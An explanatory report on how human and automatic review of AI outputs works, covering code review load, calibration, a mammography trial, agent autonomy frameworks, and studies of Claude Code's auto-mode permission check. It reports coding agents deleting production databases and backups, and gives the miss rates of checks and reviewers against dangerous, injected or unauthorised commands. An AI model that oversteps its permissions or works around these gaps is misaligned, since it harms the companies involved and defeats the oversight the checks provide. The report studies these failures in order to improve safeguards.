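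Maintainers also have a backlog of reported flaws to fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by a security company, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic counts 629 patched out of 5,087 reported. The 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report, according to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026). Even on that count, only 12% of the reported flaws have a fix, although patches take time and many of the reports are recent.

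Between early September and early November, the ledger gained 4,613 entries and 15 fixes. Duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, attributes the increase to delays, because the longer a report waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw. Cornelißen considers VulnCheck's interpretation of the ledger too harsh but its individual figures correct.

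Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without a check by an outside firm, sometimes because maintainers asked for them.

Skipping that check moves the work to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, maintainer of the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could examine, he had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, and he had not yet assessed the other nine. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but his results and theirs aren't directly comparable because the firms also count real bugs that a maintainer doesn't intend to fix. In late October, the curl project stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws,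 citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

### Code that nobody has time to read

Programmers normally submit each change to shared code as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. By April 2026 it had roughly succeeded. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

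| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Given these shares and the growth in volume, the number of pull requests no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled per reviewer. If the extra approvals had been as careful as the old ones, comments should have increased too, although a careful reviewer may sometimes find nothing to say. Pull requests written with AI also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than comparable ones written without it.

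The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, so the company saw no sudden drop in quality. Perhaps much of the earlier review caught little that mattered, or the AI reviewers made up for the loss. He and his colleagues warn, however, that reversals don't capture all defects or show whether code has become harder to maintain. The evidence also comes from a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools.

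AI reviewers don't necessarily reduce the work for people. After open-source projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). Contributions from people rose sharply in the first month, and those from bots kept rising. In a survey at a multinational company, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no link between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up. Some of the added work isn't useful. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 26% of the reviewers surveyed called low-effort AI-written contributions from newcomers a major problem.

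### When is it worth asking a person?

Reviewers who can check only some outputs should check the ones where a review prevents the most harm. Suppose an output has probability *p* of being wrong, a wrong output costs *L* if it takes effect, and asking a person costs *c*, including any harm from the delay. Letting the system act alone costs *p* × *L* on average. If the person is always right, the system should act alone only when

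*p* × *L* < *c*, or equivalently *p* < *c* ÷ *L*

If a review costs £5 and a wrong payment costs £500, a company should have a person check any payment with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. If a mistake would cost £50,000, the cut-off is 0.01%.

A reviewer with catch rate *k* prevents only *k* × *p* × *L* of the loss, so the cut-off rises to *c* ÷ (*k* × *L*). At a 50% catch rate, the cut-off for the £500 payment would be 2%. Weak review makes asking less worthwhile, but acting alone is still as risky as before. If the expected harm is still above the company's annual limit, the model shouldn't handle those payments at all.

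When the queue is full, reviewing one invoice also means leaving another unchecked. If all reviews take equally long and are equally effective, the company should rank invoices by *p* × *L* and work down the list until the reviewers run out of time.

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on pattern recognition, which includes machine reading of printed characters. Chow allowed a machine to *reject* a case, giving no answer and leaving it to be handled another way. He showed that, for any given share of rejections, the machine makes the fewest errors if it rejects every case where the probability of the most likely answer is below a fixed threshold. This *reject option* assumes that the machine's probabilities are correct.

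Chow's rule also assumes that reviewers do equally well on every case, although they find some harder than others. *Learning to defer* trains the system on records of both the model's and the reviewers' answers, so that it passes on the cases where a person is likely to do better. If a model reads a certain kind of smudged invoice correctly 70% of the time and reviewers do so 60% of the time, Chow's rule could send the invoice to a reviewer, but a system that had learned to defer would not. Training requires cases with known answers that reviewers have also judged, and what the system learned may no longer apply when the team changes.

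### The cost of overconfidence

A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it is wrong, so that outputs with a stated 10% chance of error are wrong 10% of the time. Suppose 850 of the company's 1,000 invoices are easy, with a 0.4% chance of error, and 150 are hard, with a 10% chance. A calibrated model reports those figures. An overconfident model makes exactly the same errors but reports a twentieth of each probability. Both use the 1% cut-off, and reviewers catch every error they see:

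| | Calibrated model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Reported chance of error, easy invoices | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| Reported chance of error, hard invoices | 10% | 0.5% |
| Invoices sent to a reviewer | 150 | 0 |
| Wrong payments per day | 3.4 | 18.4 |
| Daily cost of errors and review | £2,450 | £9,200 |

The two models are equally accurate, but the overconfident one costs the company £6,750 more a day. Reviewing every invoice would cost £5,000, which is less than routing with the overconfident model. With the calibrated model, one in ten invoices in the review queue is wrong, compared with one in 54 overall. The higher error rate in the queue should also help reviewers stay alert.

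*Conformal risk control* can correct this without changing the model. The company takes a random sample of past invoices with known answers, tries different cut-offs on them and chooses the one that sends the fewest to reviewers while keeping unreviewed errors within a limit. Suppose the limit is 1% of all invoices. In a sample of 1,000, the cut-off may let through at most nine errors, not ten, because the method allows for an error on the next, unseen invoice. The overconfident model would let through about 18 at its original cut-off, so the company would have to lower the cut-off until the hard invoices went to reviewers.

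The limit holds on average for new invoices from the same mix as the sample, so one group of suppliers could still suffer most of the errors. The limit may fail if suppliers change their invoices. The method also can't make a model's scores more informative, so if easy and hard invoices all had the same score, no cut-off could separate them.

### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes the Swedish MASAI trial as the first completed randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram in the Swedish programme. In the trial's AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists saw the score and, for scores of 8 or higher, marks on suspicious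 areas. They made every decision to recall a woman for further tests, so the software determined only how much human attention each examination received.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported what happened at each score among the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| AI score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
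|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Only 7% of examinations received a score of 10, but they contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. A second reader of the lower-scoring examinations would therefore have had very few cancers to find.

The full trial covered almost 106,000 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. The latest publication, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), added the *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

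| | AI-supported | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a breast cancer screening trial, radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant rise in false positives. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial met its standard but didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases" based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily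 be chance.

The higher sensitivity also needs some caution, because every cancer found at screening counts as a success. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found later, and some might never have caused harm.

The trial tested the routing, the scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. All the radiologists worked at one unit with one AI system, and most were experienced. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England has launched a three-year trial of AI tools that is due to include nearly 700,000 women.

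Chow's rule suggests dropping the single reader at scores of 1 to 7 too, because that reader also finds very little. At 50 examinations an hour, the rate that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist takes about 100 hours to find one cancer in that group. MASAI didn't test dropping this reader, but doing so would have removed about two-thirds of the readings that remained in the AI group and missed six of the 244 cancers. Whether that is acceptable depends on what radiologists could do with those hours elsewhere and on how much harm a late diagnosis does.

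### Errors with a confident score

Routing by confidence sends reviewers only the doubtful cases, so they never see an error that the model has scored as safe. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* shows how this can happen. It compared two versions of a commercial mammography model on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. But it gave that score to only 44.5% of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), compared with 45.0% for the older version.

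Under MASAI's rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have had a single reader. Some of the low scores were not mistakes, since Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Still, the upgrade helped with cancers that radiologists were already finding but not with those they had missed, so a hospital that tested the new version only on cancers found at screening would have seen just the improvement.

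In a *random audit*, a person fully checks a random share of the outputs that would otherwise go unreviewed. Because the selection doesn't depend on the model's score, the audit can find confident errors. Suppose a supplier changes its invoice layout, and the calibrated model, which had never processed the new layout, starts to misread ten of the supplier's invoices a day while reporting a 0.1% chance of error. If the company audits 2% of its 850 unreviewed invoices, or 17 a day, it will find a misread one about every five working days, and each one found represents roughly 50 misread invoices. If the company instead checked the 17 unreviewed invoices with the lowest confidence scores, it would probably never find any of the misread ones.

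Audits also expose poor calibration. The overconfident model sends no invoices to reviewers, so a 2% audit draws from all 1,000 and covers 20 a day. After 20 working days, the company should have found about seven errors in 400 audited invoices, while the model's probabilities imply fewer than one.

The auditor should work from the original invoice without seeing the model's score. The company can audit large payments more often, as long as every payment has a known chance of selection. An audit after payment prevents only later errors, unless the company can get its money back. Under the UK regulator's draft guidance, payment decisions that aren't selected for audit still count as automated.

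Most cancers missed in MASAI would eventually cause symptoms or appear at a later screening. Few organisations can rely on errors surfacing on their own, and auditing for them adds to reviewers' work. The 150 hard invoices take up 78% of the two reviewers' time, and 17 audits a day raise that to 87%. If each reviewer has a separate queue, the average wait grows from about 18 minutes to 33. A manager could shorten the queue by cancelling the audits, but the company would then learn of the misread invoices only from suppliers who complain, and overpaid suppliers may not say anything.

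## When should an AI agent be allowed to act without asking?

An AI agent can reasonably act without asking when it only reads data, or when its changes are easy to undo and someone has made clear what it may change. A person should normally approve payments, publications and permanent deletions first. But people approve almost every request an agent shows them, so designers also have to choose the few that are worth a person's attention.

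### How tools turn text into action

A language model by itself only produces text. To build an agent, developers connect the model to *tools*, such as a command line, a browser or a payment system, and tell it how to call each one. When the model writes a call in the right format, the surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the task ends.

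This cycle can run without a person. The words "delete the old backups" are harmless in a chat window, but in a tool call they take effect within moments. A *permission prompt* makes the link between output and action less direct, because the program must wait for the user's approval before it runs a call.

Suppose a company that sells concert tickets uses an agent to maintain its website. In a working draft for the financial industry, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, sort agents' actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo. The middle column below follows their grading, and the last column gives limits that would be sensible for the ticket seller:

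| Action | How hard to undo | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code | Nothing to undo | Allow |
| Editing a draft of the code | Reversible | Allow |
| Merging the draft into the shared code | Partly reversible | Ask an engineer |
| Emailing customers or publishing a price | Hard to reverse | Ask a manager |
| Paying a supplier | Irreversible | Ask, and cap the amount |
| Changing who can access the systems | Irreversible, and adds to later risks | Forbid |

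According to Hsu and colleagues, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than one that prepares a bank transfer for one-click approval, if they are judged by their actions alone. But an agent that reads customers' card details could leak them, so the draft records the sensitivity of the data separately.

The draft has no separate class for deletion, which is hard to classify. An engineer can restore a deleted file in seconds if the company keeps earlier versions, but may never recover the only copy of the company's ticket orders. The command may not show whether what it deletes can be recovered. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a routine clean-up command that removes only temporary files in one project but deletes source code and its history in another.

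### Five roles for the user

The most widely reused scale for agents describes what is left for the user to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user. Like the older levels of automation, their scale runs from full human control to almost none:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
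|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps with single steps on request | Plans and directs the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan and can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the work | Gives feedback and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone but pauses before risky actions | Approves or refuses them |
| 5 | Observer | Works alone throughout | Monitors |

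To show that the level of autonomy is a choice, Feng and colleagues imagine one agent with the same model, tools and computer at every level. Each time, the user asks it for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. A user acting as an operator plans the research and opens the datasets, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. A collaborator might let the agent read reports but keep the data analysis. When the user is a consultant, the agent reads the reports and analyses the data, and asks the user which topics to explore further.

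Autonomy in this sense is separate from *agency*, the capacity to act, which depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue *autonomy certificates* so that other developers would know how an agent behaves.

### One coding agent in three schemes

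Suppose the ticket seller's agent may read code, run tests, write changes and open pull requests, but an engineer must approve each merge. The agent can't put code into production, change access rights or read passwords. On Feng's scale, the engineer is an approver, so the agent is at level 4.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, combine the user's role with scores from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. These include reversibility, action authority, data sensitivity and *blast radius*, the number of people a failure could affect. An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or if its user is only an observer. It is low-risk only if every score is 1. Each tier has its own controls:

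| ARC tier | Examples of controls |
|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs |
| Medium | Limits on behaviour, a way to shut the agent down, enhanced monitoring |
| High | Validation by a third party, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators, possibly board approval |

The ticket seller's agent would probably be medium-risk. Its access to confidential code and its access to several internal systems each score 2, and nothing about it clearly scores 3. If the company gave it access to production systems, it would move to the high tier, even with the same model and engineer.

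When one high score decides the tier, eleven harmless features can't offset a dangerous one. But the result depends heavily on who does the scoring. Liu and colleagues give their example commerce agent a 1 for both action authority and reversibility and classify it as medium-risk, even though it makes purchases and payments. Under their rubric, full authority to execute transactions scores a 3, which would make the agent high-risk. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

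Hsu and colleagues use tiers from T0, where the agent can't act, to T4, where it acts within fixed limits without approval at the time. At T1 it helps with single actions that a person starts. An agent whose limits or fallback nobody has specified is "unprofiled", which a firm must fix or formally accept as a high risk. From T2 upwards, the evidence changes with the tier:

| Tier | What the agent does | Evidence |
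|---|---|---|
| T2 | Carries out a task, but a person approves every material action | Logs of how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject proposals, plus tests with planted mistakes |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain | Whether it asks at the right moments, and how quickly a person can take over competently |
| T4 | Acts without approval, while software blocks anything outside its limits | Tests that it can stop, limit the damage, preserve data and recover |

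The draft also sets three levels based on who gathered the evidence. At Level 1 the firm describes its agent from its own documents and settings, at Level 2 it tests the agent itself, and at Level 3 a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. In one of their examples, Hsu and colleagues place a coding agent with the same limits as the ticket seller's agent at T2. The claim lasts one month, or until the model, tools or controls change materially.

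T2 also requires genuine review. If the logs show that engineers approve merges by reflex, the agent counts as T3, whatever the settings say:

| | Feng and colleagues | ARC | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of the coding agent | Level 4 of 5 | Medium risk | T2 |
| Main basis | Designed role of the user | Scores and designed role | Settings and observed behaviour |
| If engineers approve by reflex | Still level 4 | Probably still medium | T3 |

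Hsu and colleagues' test is the most useful of the three for a company that relies on approvals, because it can show that a control exists in policy but not in practice. But they haven't settled which patterns in a log prove careful review, and they note that employers could misuse such records to punish staff. They add that a well-designed T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent whose human fallback is unreliable.

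### Approval doesn't make an action reversible

A manager's approval may make a wrong payment less likely, but it doesn't make the money easier to recover. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, therefore treat reversibility as a property of the action, determined by what the tool does and how hard the result is to undo. They combine Feng's five roles with five levels of agency. An agent at the lowest level only reasons about material it is given. The next three levels cover safe local tools, reading from outside sources, and changes that are easy to undo. The highest level covers final submissions, authoritative records and payments.

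In the formula for expected harm, approval raises the catch rate and reversibility lowers the harm per uncaught error. Suppose the ticket seller's agent wrongly deletes 100 files a year at a cost of £1,000 each, or £100,000 a year. Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers stop the same share of the deletions, the cost falls to £86,400. If the company instead keeps copies from which staff can restore 90 of the 100 files for £50 each, the cost falls to £14,500 without any approvals.

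Designers can often make an action reversible. Safin and Balta recommend *write staging*, in which the agent creates a draft or pending record that someone can correct before it becomes final. They also distinguish a *checkpoint*, which always stops the work at a fixed step to involve a person, from *escalation*, in which the agent decides when to ask for help. A checkpoint suits payments, since the company knows in advance that it wants to check them. Escalation suits unusual cases, but it fails if the agent is confidently wrong.

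Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, keeps a whole command reversible until a second model decides whether to accept its changes. Caper saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command in isolation and gives the second model a short report of what changed. If the second model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason. The second model can therefore judge the command's actual effects instead of guessing them from its text.

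In 682 tasks where a legitimate request could lead to harm, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. In 102 tasks where the command gave no sign of the harm, the rates were 7.8% with Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% with the others. Caper also blocked only 1.0% of matching harmless commands. Each system attempted each task only once, so small differences mean little, but these gaps are large.

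Caper cuts off the outside network while it runs a command, because rolling back a copy can't undo an email or a payment. This method works for editing and deleting, but someone still has to decide whether to pay or publish before the agent acts.

Two accidents show how much the damage an agent can do depends on the systems around it. In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said that a single call caused the damage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

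TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The cloud provider's interface let one call erase a storage volume and its backups without confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the live data, so they were not an independent safeguard. Access tokens with broad permissions also let the agent reach beyond the test environment.

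An agent running in Anthropic's Claude Code deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, after trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the owner then added more backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion, but changed nothing about the agent. These measures would limit the damage from the agent's next mistake without reducing its error rate.

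### Do permission prompts stop dangerous commands?

In August 2026, Anthropic made *auto mode* the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. In this mode, actions go ahead only if they pass an automatic check, which is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start in auto mode on every plan when used in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

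Anthropic begins its case for the change by noting that people approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. The difference suggests that people think harder about plans. But the 97% doesn't prove carelessness, just as the benefits clerk's 98% didn't, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

Many users had also turned off most prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Without an automatic check, many people would therefore realistically have had no check at all.

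To compare the two kinds of review, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the automatic check blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

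| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring an agent to get approval from both the check and a tester would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point more than the check alone. The testers stopped only about 5% of the commands that the check missed, so the two tended to miss the same ones.

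If the ticket seller accepts 10 uncaught dangerous commands a year, its agent can propose about 91 a year with the automatic check, or about 12 with reviewers like these testers.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Declining attention and the rarity of dangerous commands could both contribute. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so engineers guarding their company's database might do better. The study is strong evidence that routine prompts are a weak safeguard, but 13.6% isn't a reliable estimate for every workplace.

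Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how harmful each session's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

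This comparison covers real work, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. People who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode causes harm overall.

Deliberate attacks are a harder test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, added synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again with attacks it had withheld. Across the shared and withheld attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The stronger check caught about half of the withheld attacks that had previously been missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had studied. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate on real work, since these attacks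 were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested *prompt injection*, in which text that the agent reads contains hostile instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts had succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection seems to come from the models themselves.

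Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking for confirmation. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone ahead, and he wants more independent tests. He also prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would limit the damage from any command the check misses.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the check is meant never to approve sending private code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own prohibitions. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

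Returning to manual approval gives the decision to people, who stopped few dangerous commands in the study. But a prompt after three blocks is unusual and a sign that something may be wrong, so people may pay more attention to it than to a routine prompt, although the study didn't test this.

### When nobody stated the limits

The automatic check does much worse when the user's request leaves its limits unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for work on software systems. Each makes the user's aim clear but leaves open exactly what the agent may change or how much risk is acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode's check missed 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's permission (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

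Part of the problem was that 36.8% of the actions never reached the check. Of those that did, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Anthropic had reported a 17% miss rate and 0.4% false alarms on real traffic. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and don't consider the two results contradictory.

In a November follow-up, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code, along with OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The three products' checks approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's permission. The 54% figure, for Claude Code, is based on only 24 such actions. The checks blocked authorised and unauthorised actions at rates that did not differ significantly.

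In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of work tickets without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the check allows it. The benchmark counts this as a miss because the user meant only their own files. Of the 143 unauthorised actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that, like this one, appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

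Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change, and ran the checks again on the same actions:

| | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

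The starting figures differ slightly from those in the first test because the checks can give different results when repeated. Using a stronger model for the check brought no comparable improvement. In Claude Code, it cut the misses from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict and the product treats a refusal as a block. The stronger model also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

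Stating the limits helped both the checks and the agents. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence stating the limits, none proposed an unauthorised action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex, but only from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

These results probably show the most that clear limits can achieve, because the added sentences came from the benchmark's own answers. A busy engineer might forget a rule or state it wrongly. Some errors remained even with clear limits. In 16 cases, Codex's check rated an action as poorly authorised but approved it anyway, nearly always on the grounds that its effects were small or reversible. Being able to restore a colleague's files reduces the harm of deleting them, but it doesn't give the agent permission to do so.

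Anthropic's study and AmPermBench measure different errors. In Anthropic's study, the check blocked 89% of plainly dangerous commands, which can be recognised with general knowledge of what commands do. AmPermBench mostly contains ordinary commands aimed at the wrong object, so a check has to know what the user meant to catch them. Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that risky actions might pass when the user's intent is ambiguous.

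How well the check protects a company therefore depends on which error its agent makes more often. If nine in ten of the ticket agent's bad actions are plainly dangerous and the rest exceed unstated limits, the check catches about 85% of them overall, given catch rates of 89% for the first kind and 46% for the second. If the two kinds are equally common, it catches about 68%.

A user reviewing the agent's actions might have an advantage when limits are unstated, because users often know who owns which files. Yang and colleagues didn't test this. But a user who approves actions by reflex won't use that knowledge, so asking for the limits before the agent starts may be more effective.

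### Does asking more often wear out the reviewer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents make people less able to oversee them, even though more human oversight is the usual response to an agent's mistakes. Users have to pursue their own goal while approving actions, following a long plan and foreseeing side effects. The agent produces more material than they can read, and many approvals are routine, so users fall back on quick judgements.

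Over time, users can also lose the skill to judge the work or take it over, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an *irony of automation* in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that poor approvals could affect future agents. If developers treat each approval as a sign of success, training may favour confident summaries that tired users accept without checking.

Anthropic's experiment supports the first part of this argument, since testers stopped fewer commands after many prompts. The experiment was too short to detect a loss of skill, and Mitchell and colleagues present the effect on training only as a possibility.

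One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the plan is still changing. Anthropic's figures suggest that many users have adapted by approving nearly everything or turning off approval prompts.

Mitchell and colleagues think better explanations and records help but, unlike others, consider them insufficient, partly because better screens can't prevent fatigue in a long session. They therefore want companies to rotate reviewers, schedule breaks and have people regularly do the work without AI.

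The strongest reply to Mitchell and colleagues' concern is to ask people less often and at better moments. They accept much of this, and propose reserving approval for decisions that need human judgement and letting software check the rest. An agent could also finish a unit of work and show all the changes at once, so that the reviewer can see how they fit together. Planted errors would show whether reviewers still notice mistakes, and a reviewer who missed one could take a break or be retrained. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could turn such monitoring into surveillance.

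Some users already require approval for actions that are hard to undo, as Hsu and colleagues' grading would suggest. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each action by hand when he changes production systems. At Garner Health, a manager has configured auto mode not to approve emails and messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers, so their experience isn't evidence that requiring approval in these cases reduces harm.

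Suppose the ticket seller's agent proposes 1,000 actions a week, of which five are dangerous. If an engineer must approve all of them and stops 13.6% of the dangerous ones, she prevents an average of 0.68 a week. If the agent asks only about the 20 actions that are hardest to undo, and these include four of the dangerous ones, she needs to stop 17% of those four to prevent as many. One prompt in five would then be about a dangerous action, instead of one in 200, which should make the dangerous actions easier to notice.

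The drawback is that she would see less of the agent's work and might understand each request less well. She would also not see the fifth dangerous action. The automatic check would probably stop it if it were plainly destructive, but might not if it broke an unstated rule. The company could reduce both problems by first having her approve a plan that lists the records and systems the agent may change.

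## How much evidence is needed before human checks are relaxed?

An organisation can relax a human check once it has good evidence that the model's error rate would be tolerable without it. If a test finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of cases, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. Some failures have to be so rare that no practical test is large enough to show that they are. In the meantime, the organisation can limit the risk through *staged release*, widening what the system may do without review in steps and taking each step only if the last one went well.

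### The rule of three

Suppose the company whose model reads 1,000 invoices a day wants to stop reviewing them. It thoroughly checks *n* invoices and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, each invoice has a 1 − *p* chance of being right, so the chance that all *n* are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The company then finds the error rate at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

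Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

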